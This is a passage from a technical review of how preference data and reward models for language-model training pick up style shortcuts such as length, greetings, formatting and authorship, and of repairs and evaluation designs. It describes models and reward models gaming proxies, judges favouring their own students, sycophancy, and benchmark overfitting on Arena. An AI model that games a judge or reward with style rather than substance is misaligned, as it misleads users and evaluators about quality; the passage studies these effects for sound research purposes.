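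The reward model agreed with the labels more often on Code-Preference-Pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest this is because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot than differences in prose. But the reward model could also have been rewarding the comments, in which case its agreement is weak evidence of the code's quality.

A disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the reward model was trained on other preference datasets and may have picked up their biases. But there is some evidence that disagreements are informative. Two models trained only on the HelpSteer3 pairs where the reward model agreed with the label averaged 0.3–0.5 points higher on two sets of benchmarks than the same models trained on all the pairs. Keeping only the pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered the averages by 0.2–1.5 points. These changes are small, but they suggest that selecting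 pairs with wide reward gaps is a poor substitute for having correct labels.

Experts may share the weaknesses of NADA's team leads, possibly including a preference for long answers and familiar prose. If they also disagree with one another as often as those leads did, we can't use their judgments to determine which labels are wrong.

### Comparing several judges

The last check is to give the same pairs to judges from different developers and measure how often they agree and how often each one picks the longer or more heavily formatted response. If one judge prefers such responses much more strongly than the others do, there is good reason to suspect it is biased, but this check will miss biases that the judges share.

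Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran their agreement audit with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, their default judge, and repeated it with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three judges rated chosen responses more agreeable than rejected ones in every dataset. The gap was 7.1–10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6–10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5–3.4 in Community Alignment. The judges graded somewhat different subsets, which may explain part of the variation between them.

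The judges agreed much less on individual pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When asked which response was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, any two judges gave the same verdict in 54–61% of cases. Cohen's κ, which uses the same scale as the Fleiss' κ reported for NADA, was between 0.29 and 0.41. Errors in individual verdicts can cancel out in an average over thousands of pairs, so these judges may be good enough to measure a dataset's overall leaning. They would be much less reliable for deciding which pairs to relabel or delete.

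In validation, the default judge matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples (92%) when deciding whether a response agreed inappropriately. On the preference data, it matched Claude 4.5 Sonnet's decision on the same question for only 71% of responses, and it flagged 42.1% of them, while Claude flagged 32.2%. The validation examples may have been easier than ordinary conversations, which is a good reason to validate a judge on a sample of the dataset it will audit.

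## Repairs to the data and to the training objective

A developer who finds a shortcut can change the preference pairs, the training loss or both. Curci and colleagues aim for pairs in which no spurious feature is a useful predictor of the label. Every way of achieving this means giving up something, usually data, money or some real information about quality.

### Balancing the pairs that already exist

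The easiest repair is to discard pairs. In the invented dataset from earlier, the chosen response has a greeting in 95% of pairs and is correct in 80%. Suppose the developer keeps every pair in which the rejected response has the greeting, plus an equally large random sample of those in which the chosen response has it. This leaves only 10% of the pairs, but the correct response is now chosen in 80% of them whether or not it has the greeting, so the best weight on greetings is zero.

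The same procedure works for length, lists or authorship, and developers should apply it separately to each subject. It removes an imbalance that remains when developers only cap the length gap, as *LLM-jp-4* does. In Huang and Goyal's mixed dataset, where Gemma won about 70% of the time, balancing the pairs so that each author wins equally often would keep about 60% of them. If one author always wins, balancing would leave no pairs, and the developer needs new ones, for example with both answers from one model.

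Balancing removes only the cues that someone has measured. The controls in *More is Less*, which changed length, format or relevance one at a time, hardly improved safety.

### Revising the rejected answer

Another option is to create the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. The developer gives a model the prompt, the rejected answer and a description of its fault, and tells it to fix the fault with as few changes as possible. If the answer says that Mars has three moons, the revision might only change "three" to "two".

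DPO handles such pairs well. Each token's probability depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so every token before the first edit contributes the same amount to both answers and cancels out of the margin. Unchanged tokens after the edit don't cancel exactly, because the model predicts them from a different context.

The revising model still edits every chosen response, so any habit in its edits, such as adding "approximately", will predict the label. Small edits don't rule out likelihood displacement, since Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits didn't predict it.

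### Counterfactual pairs can overshoot

Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, which add a style feature to the rejected response, brought reward models closer to human preferences on average but overcorrected for some features. To see how, suppose the developer in the greeting example adds one new pair for every ordinary pair, with the greeting always on the rejected response and the chosen response correct 80% of the time. The weight on greetings drops from 2.94 to −0.10, which is almost ideal. With two new pairs for every ordinary pair, the weight drops to −0.77, so the model penalizes greetings.

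### How a tie works

Ties avoid this problem because neither style wins more often. An earlier method, *TODO* (2024), added ties to the preference model as a third outcome. Moya and colleagues keep the DPO loss unchanged and train on ties as ordinary labelled pairs, choosing the winner at random.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues build each tie from the chosen response of an ordinary pair. They restyle that response while keeping its content, then pair the two versions, leaving out the original rejected response. For the Mars answer, a developer could delete the greeting and turn the bulleted list into a sentence.

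Because the restyled version wins half the time, the rewriter's habits don't predict the label as they do in counterfactual pairs.

Let $d$ be the difference in style features between the two versions, and $m$ the difference in their implicit rewards. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie is

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when $m$ is 0. At a margin of 2.94, the greeting's weight in the example, it is 1.52. The gradient with respect to the model's style weights (before multiplying by $\beta$) is

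$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

The function $\tanh$ ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a tie weakens any preference the model has between the two versions. This effect grows with the strength of the preference, up to a limit. The two versions have the same content, so a tie does not directly change the weight for correctness.

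If the model already gives both versions the same reward, $m$ is 0 and the two possible labels would push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so the gradient vanishes. In practice each tie gets one label at random, so the pushes cancel only on average. Every tie is in this position at the start of DPO. Ties begin to matter once training on the ordinary pairs has made the model favour greetings.

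### Ties in the greeting example

The following calculation, like the earlier ones, uses invented data. Add one tie for every ordinary pair, with a greeting on one of its two versions. The best weights for correctness, $w_c$, and the greeting, $w_s$, now satisfy

$$0.77\,\sigma(w_c+w_s)+0.23\,\sigma(w_c-w_s)=0.80$$

$$0.77\,\sigma(w_c+w_s)-0.23\,\sigma(w_c-w_s)=0.72-\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{w_s}{2}\right)$$

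The correct answer has the greeting in 77% of ordinary pairs. Without the $\tanh$ term, the equations give the old weights, 1.39 for correctness and 2.94 for the greeting. With it, they give about 1.09 and 0.78. The table compares this repair with the others, and its last two columns give the model's estimated chance that the correct answer wins.

| Repair | Weight on correctness | Weight on greeting | Correct answer has the greeting | Rival has the greeting |
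|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 2.94 | 99% | 17% |
| Balancing, with 10% of pairs kept | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| One counterfactual pair per ordinary pair | 1.39 | −0.10 | 78% | 82% |
| Two counterfactual pairs per ordinary pair | 1.39 | −0.77 | 65% | 90% |
| One tie per four ordinary pairs | 1.02 | 1.61 | 93% | 36% |
| One tie per ordinary pair | 1.09 | 0.78 | 87% | 58% |
| Three ties per ordinary pair | 1.23 | 0.33 | 83% | 71% |

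With one tie per ordinary pair, the model picks the correct answer in 58% of conflicts instead of 17%. Adding more ties moves the weight on greetings closer to zero but never below it.

The weight on correctness also falls at first, but much less than the weight on greetings, and it recovers as the number of ties grows. Moya and colleagues still describe ties as reducing spurious learning without degrading the learning of core features.

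With more than about 0.63 ties per ordinary pair, the model gives the correct answer the higher reward in every pair. It then agrees with only 80% of the ordinary labels, down from 95%, so the unrepaired model would still score higher on those labels.

Moya and colleagues also prove a bound for their small-margin model. If style features vary independently and by equal amounts, then

$$\frac{\text{style weight with ties}}{\text{style weight without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha v_P}{\alpha v_P+(1-\alpha)v_T}$$

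Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, and $v_P$ and $v_T$ are the average squared style differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. If the two kinds of pair are equally common and vary equally in style, adding ties at least halves the style weight. In the example, the style weight fell by 73%, although the margins there are too large for the bound to apply strictly.

### What ties did in experiments

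For the small neural network described earlier, training with ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% on data with the style correlation reversed, without lowering accuracy on data like the training set. The share of ties used is unclear because Moya and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 0.75 but define it as the share of ordinary pairs in one place and describe it as the share of ties in another.

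For the hotel task, the researchers looked for hotels that were almost equally good but had very different irrelevant details. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Irrelevant details in the test | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Uncorrelated | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The gains are large, but the model with ties oddly did better on the reversed test than on the uncorrelated one. Any remaining reliance on the irrelevant details should hurt performance most when the correlation is reversed, so perhaps the tests differ in difficulty.

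A tie with no margin teaches the model nothing, so a developer can save computation by choosing ties with large margins. *Selective Tie Learning* tests this. The developer trains a model on the ordinary pairs, measures how strongly it prefers one version of each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the strongest preferences. The developer then trains a new model from the original starting point. Selecting the ties requires only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each version.

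Another method, which needs more computation, estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on style. Influence depends on both the direction and the strength of a tie's push during training, because the ordinary pairs counteract it and the other weights readjust. Some ties increase the reliance on style. In the simplified model, the method correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties. Using margins alone worked about as well in most tests.

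The language-model experiments used a new version of the hotel task and an emoji task. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers always won. It usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. With 500 ties, the results on the reversed tests were as follows.

| Task | Ties picked at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

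On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool, because the selected and random sets then contain almost the same ties.

In both tasks the researchers knew exactly which features were irrelevant and could replace or delete them without changing anything else. Tone and phrasing are much harder to separate from content, and Moya and colleagues say that building reliable ties at scale is still an open problem. They suggest restyling answers along several likely dimensions, such as length and formatting, when the developer can only guess at the shortcut. A developer with no guess could pair answers to other prompts, such as two answers about cooking for a question about Mars, since both are equally useless to the person asking.

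Ties also depend on the judgment of whoever decides that two answers are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* raised the case of a developer who can't measure real quality, only run a careful check that correlates with it. The reply agreed that ties can't take a model beyond that check, but said they would still reduce its reliance on cruder signs of quality.

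### Correcting for length in the loss

A developer can also leave the pairs alone and change the objective. Suppose the developer subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the mixing share above). Repeating the DPO derivation with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

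The last term uses length to account for part of the label, so the model doesn't have to fit that part. If $\alpha=0.01$ and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the formula gives that response a 73% chance of winning before training starts. The pair's gradient weight is then 0.27, instead of 0.5 without the term. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Pairs in which the shorter response wins therefore have more influence on training. The developer has to choose $\alpha$, and too large a value will teach the model to be terse.

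Length normalisation instead divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so a long answer can't get a large implicit reward just by having more terms in the sum. Curci and colleagues define their DPO loss this way, and half of their models still got worse on pairs from two fixed Qwen models. Correcting for length doesn't remove the other differences in how two authors write.

Park and colleagues published a length penalty for DPO in 2024. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists it among five repairs after which the quality of answers fell in at least one setting.

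### Averaging over contexts

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the circumstances in which people wrote a prompt can also affect how they judge the answers. In HH-RLHF, annotators were looking for either helpful or harmless answers. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts, each community has its own idea of a good reply.

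One method adds a description of a context to the prompt, computes the DPO loss, repeats this for several contexts and averages the losses. This comes from causal inference, where averaging over a common cause of two variables can remove the misleading part of their correlation. The method assumes that the developer has recorded every such cause.

The published algorithm doesn't seem to do quite what the theory requires. It inserts the same sampled contexts into every prompt and keeps the original label, so a request for a poem also appears as if it came from the harmlessness task. The model never learns which context produced which label, and the method may work more like adding random tags to the prompts.

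Le and colleagues trained three small models on each dataset. Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response got the higher implicit reward, was 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher with the new method than with ordinary DPO. Every published accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the test had only 256 pairs and that the gains were 2 to 15 pairs. When a judge model compared the trained models' answers with the datasets' chosen responses, the new method's win rate was 0.3 to 2.2 points higher than DPO's in five of six cases. In the sixth, it was 57.5%, compared with 58.2% for DPO.

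Even a sound version of this adjustment would not remove a source confound. If the stronger model wrote every chosen response, authorship would predict which response was chosen just as well after averaging over contexts.

### Splitting the reward model's representation

A reward model normally converts an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes a score from all of them. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split this representation into a causal part, which should contain what matters to people, and a non-causal part for everything else. They compute the score from the causal part only.

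The CausalRM model has three further components. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. A second predictor learns to predict the winner from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make that prediction harder. A decoder rebuilds the original representation from the two parts, so that the model can't meet the other goals by discarding information.

The researchers tested it with an artificial shortcut, adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. A rule that picks the response with this prefix, and guesses when both or neither have it, gets 80% of those labels right. In the test set, the prefix appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

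| Reward model | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM, which limits information but doesn't split it | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

Training with CausalRM also produced better language models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy on problems like those in training was 74.0% with CausalRM, 67.8% with the standard reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative. On other mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 89.6% with CausalRM, 83.1% with the standard reward model and 88.5% with the best alternative.

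Why the method works is less clear. Nothing in the loss identifies which features are causal. The prefix predicts the winner, so training favors keeping it in the causal part, and the second predictor adds pressure to remove it from the non-causal part. In theory, the prefix should therefore end up in the causal part, where it does harm. The limit on information may explain much of the method's success, since InfoRM has a similar limit and avoided most of the standard model's drop in performance. If so, the method might protect less against a shortcut that takes very little information to store, or that predicts the label even better.

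### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues raise the most serious objection to all these repairs. Style features are correlated, so a model that can no longer earn reward through one may rely more on another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

Researchers tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model scored each answer, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

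| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence expressed in answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (ROC-AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the repair successful.

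The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. This explains the extra confidence better than it explains the 15-point drop in accuracy. A strong penalty may also have damaged the answers directly, by leaving less room for reasoning. The repair made the model worse in either case, but only the researchers' explanation involves one bias replacing another.

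The effect of a length penalty isn't always predictable from correlations. Among 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people describing personal conflicts, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Ties can have the same side effect. In an invented example that leaves out correctness, exactly one response in each pair has a greeting and exactly one has an emoji. The chosen response has the greeting in 80% of pairs and the emoji in 80%, and in 90% of pairs one response has both. Ordinary DPO gives each feature a weight of 0.80. Adding one tie per pair that varies only the greeting lowers the greeting's weight to 0.19 but raises the emoji's to 1.24. Adding ties that vary both features would lower both weights.

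*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* proposes PRISM, a reward-learning objective that addresses several shortcuts at once. Lamparth and colleagues agree that a developer needs to track more than one feature, but argue that the trained model still needs to be checked even when several are corrected together. They classify the possible results of a repair using two questions.

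| | Real quality improves | Real quality does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Other shortcuts stay the same | Success | Overcorrection, or no effect |
| Other shortcuts change | Improvement with a hidden side effect | Substitution |

No score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses real quality. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but a different language model to be trained. Every fixed-test score is identical across the four, but training leads to success in one, a hidden side effect in another, substitution in the third and overcorrection in the last.

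A published method that adjusts reward scores for length shows a similar gap. The team re-tested it on five reward models. When all AlpacaEval answers were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training a language model involves comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the adjusted reward models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias.

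The team also surveyed 30 published repairs. Twelve reported that the trained language model improved but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution, and 13 didn't measure the trained model's real quality at all. In the other five, quality fell. The published results aren't enough to certify any of the 30 as a success, though some may have worked.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward model before trusting it. The developer briefly trains a language model with it, or generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, then compares length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness before and after the correction. The test should include at least two language models from different families. Developers should also report changes in the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but doubles the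 weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. The test still requires a good measure of correctness and a list of the features that might change.

### Length and structure that carry content

Overcorrection can happen even if no other shortcut changes. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. The correction may be too strong, which the developer can fix by weakening it, or the feature may carry real information about quality, which is lost when the feature is removed. They suggest measuring quality at several correction strengths to tell which cause applies.

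Length often falls into the second case. NADA's experts wanted answers that set out the positions of different scholars, and a developer who balanced the pairs by length could discard many of the examples that do this. Structure raises the same problem, because numbered steps help in a repair manual but add little to a one-line fact. A developer can lose fewer good examples by correcting for length and structure separately within each kind of task.

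Restyling can also delete content by accident. Suppose a model shortens the Mars answer to create a tie and drops the detail that Phobos is the larger moon. The developer labels the two versions as equally good, and training then teaches that the detail doesn't matter. An expert who checks a sample of the ties should look for missing facts as well as new mistakes.

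## Testing whether the trained model learned substance

Developers often test a trained model by having a judge model compare its answers with another model's and counting how often the trained model wins. If that judge also labelled the training pairs, a shortcut learned from those labels can raise the win rate.

The invented judge from earlier gives a style feature half as much weight as quality. If training raises the style feature by one standard deviation but leaves the average quality of a model's answers unchanged, the score gap between new and old answers averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22. The judge therefore prefers the new model on 66% of prompts, while a judge that ignored style would prefer it on 50%.

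### When the grader is related to the data

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much a judge overrates a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then used SFT to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the "student", on each set of answers, and had the same three models judge the students against each other.

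Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$. The leakage score for two generators is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student a 55.1% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini's figure for its own student was 16.9% above the corresponding average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

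The score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. It can't show which judge is biased, and it wouldn't detect a bias they share. Li and colleagues describe leakage as widespread, but every large score in their main experiment involved Gemini. Those scores ranged from 16.4% to 27.9% across two student models, while the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with the other.

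The team also varied the relationship between the generator and the judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers (inheritance) | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, close versions, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

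Inheritance is hard to rule out, even when the judge comes from a different company, because developers often don't disclose which models wrote their training data.

All of these scores come from SFT. With DPO the score was 5.2%, and when the generators' answers appeared only as examples in the student's prompt, it was −2.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs carries less risk of memorisation. However, the generator also wrote the answers in the SFT experiment, whereas in the DPO experiment it only picked the better of two. A DPO dataset in which the generator also writes the chosen responses could produce a leakage score far above 5.2%.

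The judges performed close to chance when asked to recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge isn't enough to detect the problem. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When another model removed the answers' stylistic habits before judging, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

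In a separate test on comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4's errors favoured related models by 17.8 points. Simple fixes did not reduce the bias, which was 18.3 points after a warning against self-preference and 18.7 after paraphrasing. A correction estimated from similar labelled comparisons cut it to 7.3, but developers need human labels to calculate that correction.

### Higher judge scores, less knowledge

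A judge from a different model family may still score the same style highly. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) introduced SOS-Bench to check judge scores against questions with known answers. It combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 data points in all.

The table gives scores for three Llama-3-8B models before and after DPO training on UltraFeedback. Each model had first been through SFT on a different dataset. Only the Arena-Hard scores depend on a judge model.

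| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose sharply while world knowledge fell each time. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. But the Magpie model became safer, so style doesn't fully explain its higher judge score. Feuer and colleagues note that another preference dataset might give different results, and that some alternatives to DPO did better.

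Their abstract's claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with these concrete measures is too strong. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

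The researchers also altered the answers of their top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. These changes aren't equal in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the error only one, but few users would prefer a polite wrong answer to a short correct one.

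Four judges gave each of several qualities its own rating, along with an overall rating. Their style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall ratings, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety. Each judge gave all its ratings together, so a good overall impression may have raised the style rating, rather than good style raising the overall rating.

Later findings raise similar doubts about scores based on human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of results on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data makes overfitting possible. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A high rank on Arena shows that voters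 like a model's answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are right.

### Win rates adjusted for length and style

The length-corrected AlpacaEval scores reported earlier come from a regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the chance that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

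The $\theta$ terms describe the two models' general strength, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for prompt $x$ being harder for one model than the other. After the formula is fitted, setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted win rate over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

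Length-Controlled AlpacaEval tested its length adjustment by telling a GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed and comparing the results with the model's ordinary answers. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but the adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, so the benchmark better predicts human votes, including any preference for style those votes reflect.

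A developer can still influence the adjusted win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Some of that variation may reflect a real difference in quality, since very short answers can leave out things the user needs.

Arena makes a similar adjustment to human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models. They divide each length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

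GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone.

These adjustments are easy to make and show when a model's lead depends on a measured feature. They can't correct for unmeasured features, such as an expert's phrasing. They also can't separate padding from useful content, so an adjusted win rate wouldn't have shown whether NADA's longer answers won because they were longer or because they were more complete.

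### Tests that pull style and substance apart

Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without a judge model. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and the style of the response does not affect the result. But the task has to test the behaviour that the preference pairs were meant to teach. If the aim was to make a model admit doubt, a mathematics score is little evidence of success. A better test would mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented moons, and count how often the model expresses doubt about each kind. A model that had only learned to hedge would express doubt about both.

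For behaviour without a checkable answer, a developer can have experts from outside the project compare answers blind. These experts are less likely than NADA's team leads to favour the project's house style, and they can spot errors that a judge misses. They may still prefer longer answers, and their choice alone doesn't show why they made it. The developer can make the comparison more informative by having the experts mark errors before they choose and by reporting how often they agree.

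Another option is to write pairs in which style and substance conflict, such as a plain right answer and a warm, bulleted wrong one, and check which answer gets the higher implicit reward from the trained model. The model in the greeting example would fail every such pair. Failure is good evidence of a shortcut, though it doesn't show how often the shortcut causes trouble in ordinary use. Developers should also give these pairs to their graders, including the human ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a worrying bias in how factual errors affected the ratings.

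None of these tests shows which part of the training data caused an improvement. To find out, a developer needs an ablation, in which a second model is trained on the same pairs after the style of both responses has been equalised. If the improvement disappears, style was probably responsible. If it remains, the equalised features can't explain it, although other features still could. Equalising the style might also delete content or introduce errors, so the developer needs a control before attributing a drop in performance to style.

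### What post-training does to prose

Even a model that has learned the right behaviour may pick up a recognisable style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings from human essays, stories, news and other texts. They kept only continuations close in length to the human originals. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts.

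Part of the gap comes from the prompts, because the post-trained models received theirs in a chat format. When the researchers gave three pairs of models identical prompts, the post-trained versions still had detection rates 31 to 90 points higher.

The team then tried to remove the style without retraining. They averaged each model's internal states while it wrote, subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's, and scaled the result to get a direction $v$ of length 1. During writing, they removed the part of each internal state $x$ that lies along this direction:

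$$x \leftarrow x-\alpha(x\cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha=1$, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points for seven of the 11 models, but by only about 6 points for OLMo 3 7B and a Tülu 3 model.

In one story, a post-trained model wrote, "The storm was upon us, rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds." With the direction removed, the model's version began, "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it." An opinion piece lost its rhetorical question and the heading "The Myopia of Cash Flow Positivity" but kept its argument, while a college essay ended up with broken grammar.

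Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, rated the plainer, altered texts 0.76 points lower than the unaltered ones for fluency and 0.74 lower for relevance on a five-point scale. The unaltered texts had scored 1.69 and 2.82 points higher than the base models' texts, so most of the improvement from post-training survived. One of the researchers rated 60 pairs blind and found a gap of 0.50 for fluency and none for relevance. The five models in these quality tests included OLMo 3 7B, whose style hardly changed, so the average may understate the loss in quality for models where the method works. A weaker setting, such as $\alpha=0.25$, also cut detection sharply and may be a better compromise.

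It is unclear how much of this style comes from preference pairs. Anand and colleagues report that the removable part of the style was generally strongest after SFT. For the Tülu 3 family, removing the direction lowered Pangram's rate for college essays by 51 points after SFT and not at all after DPO. But this measures how much of the style can be removed by removing one direction, not how much each stage added. DPO might have strengthened the style or spread it over several directions. The researchers say separating the causes would require controlled training runs.

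### A design for a convincing test

The test below combines these methods. All five versions of the model start from the same SFT checkpoint, and the four trained versions use the same number of pairs.

| Version | Preference training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | The level before DPO |
| Original | The original pairs | The full effect of the data |
| Equalised | A model rewrites both responses in one plain style | The effect of content |
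| Paraphrased | The same model rewrites both but keeps their styles | Side effects of rewriting |
| Style only | Two paraphrases of the chosen response, with the one in the chosen style as winner and the one in the rejected style as loser | The effect of style |

Before training, an expert checks a sample of the rewrites for lost facts, and a classifier predicts the labels from surface features alone. Its accuracy on the equalised pairs should be close to 50%. Each version needs at least three training runs, because a single run can show an apparent effect by chance.

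The main test should use new questions that have checkable answers and call for the intended behaviour, including some where the learned style would be out of place. Outside experts then compare answers from the different versions of the model without knowing which version wrote which answer. A judge model with no known connection to the models that wrote or labelled the data can cover more prompts, and it should grade the answers both as written and after restyling. The judge that labelled the data can also grade them, but only to show how much its verdicts differ from the other graders'.

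About 800 comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 55% four times out of five. With 150, the margin of error is 8 percentage points either way, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed.

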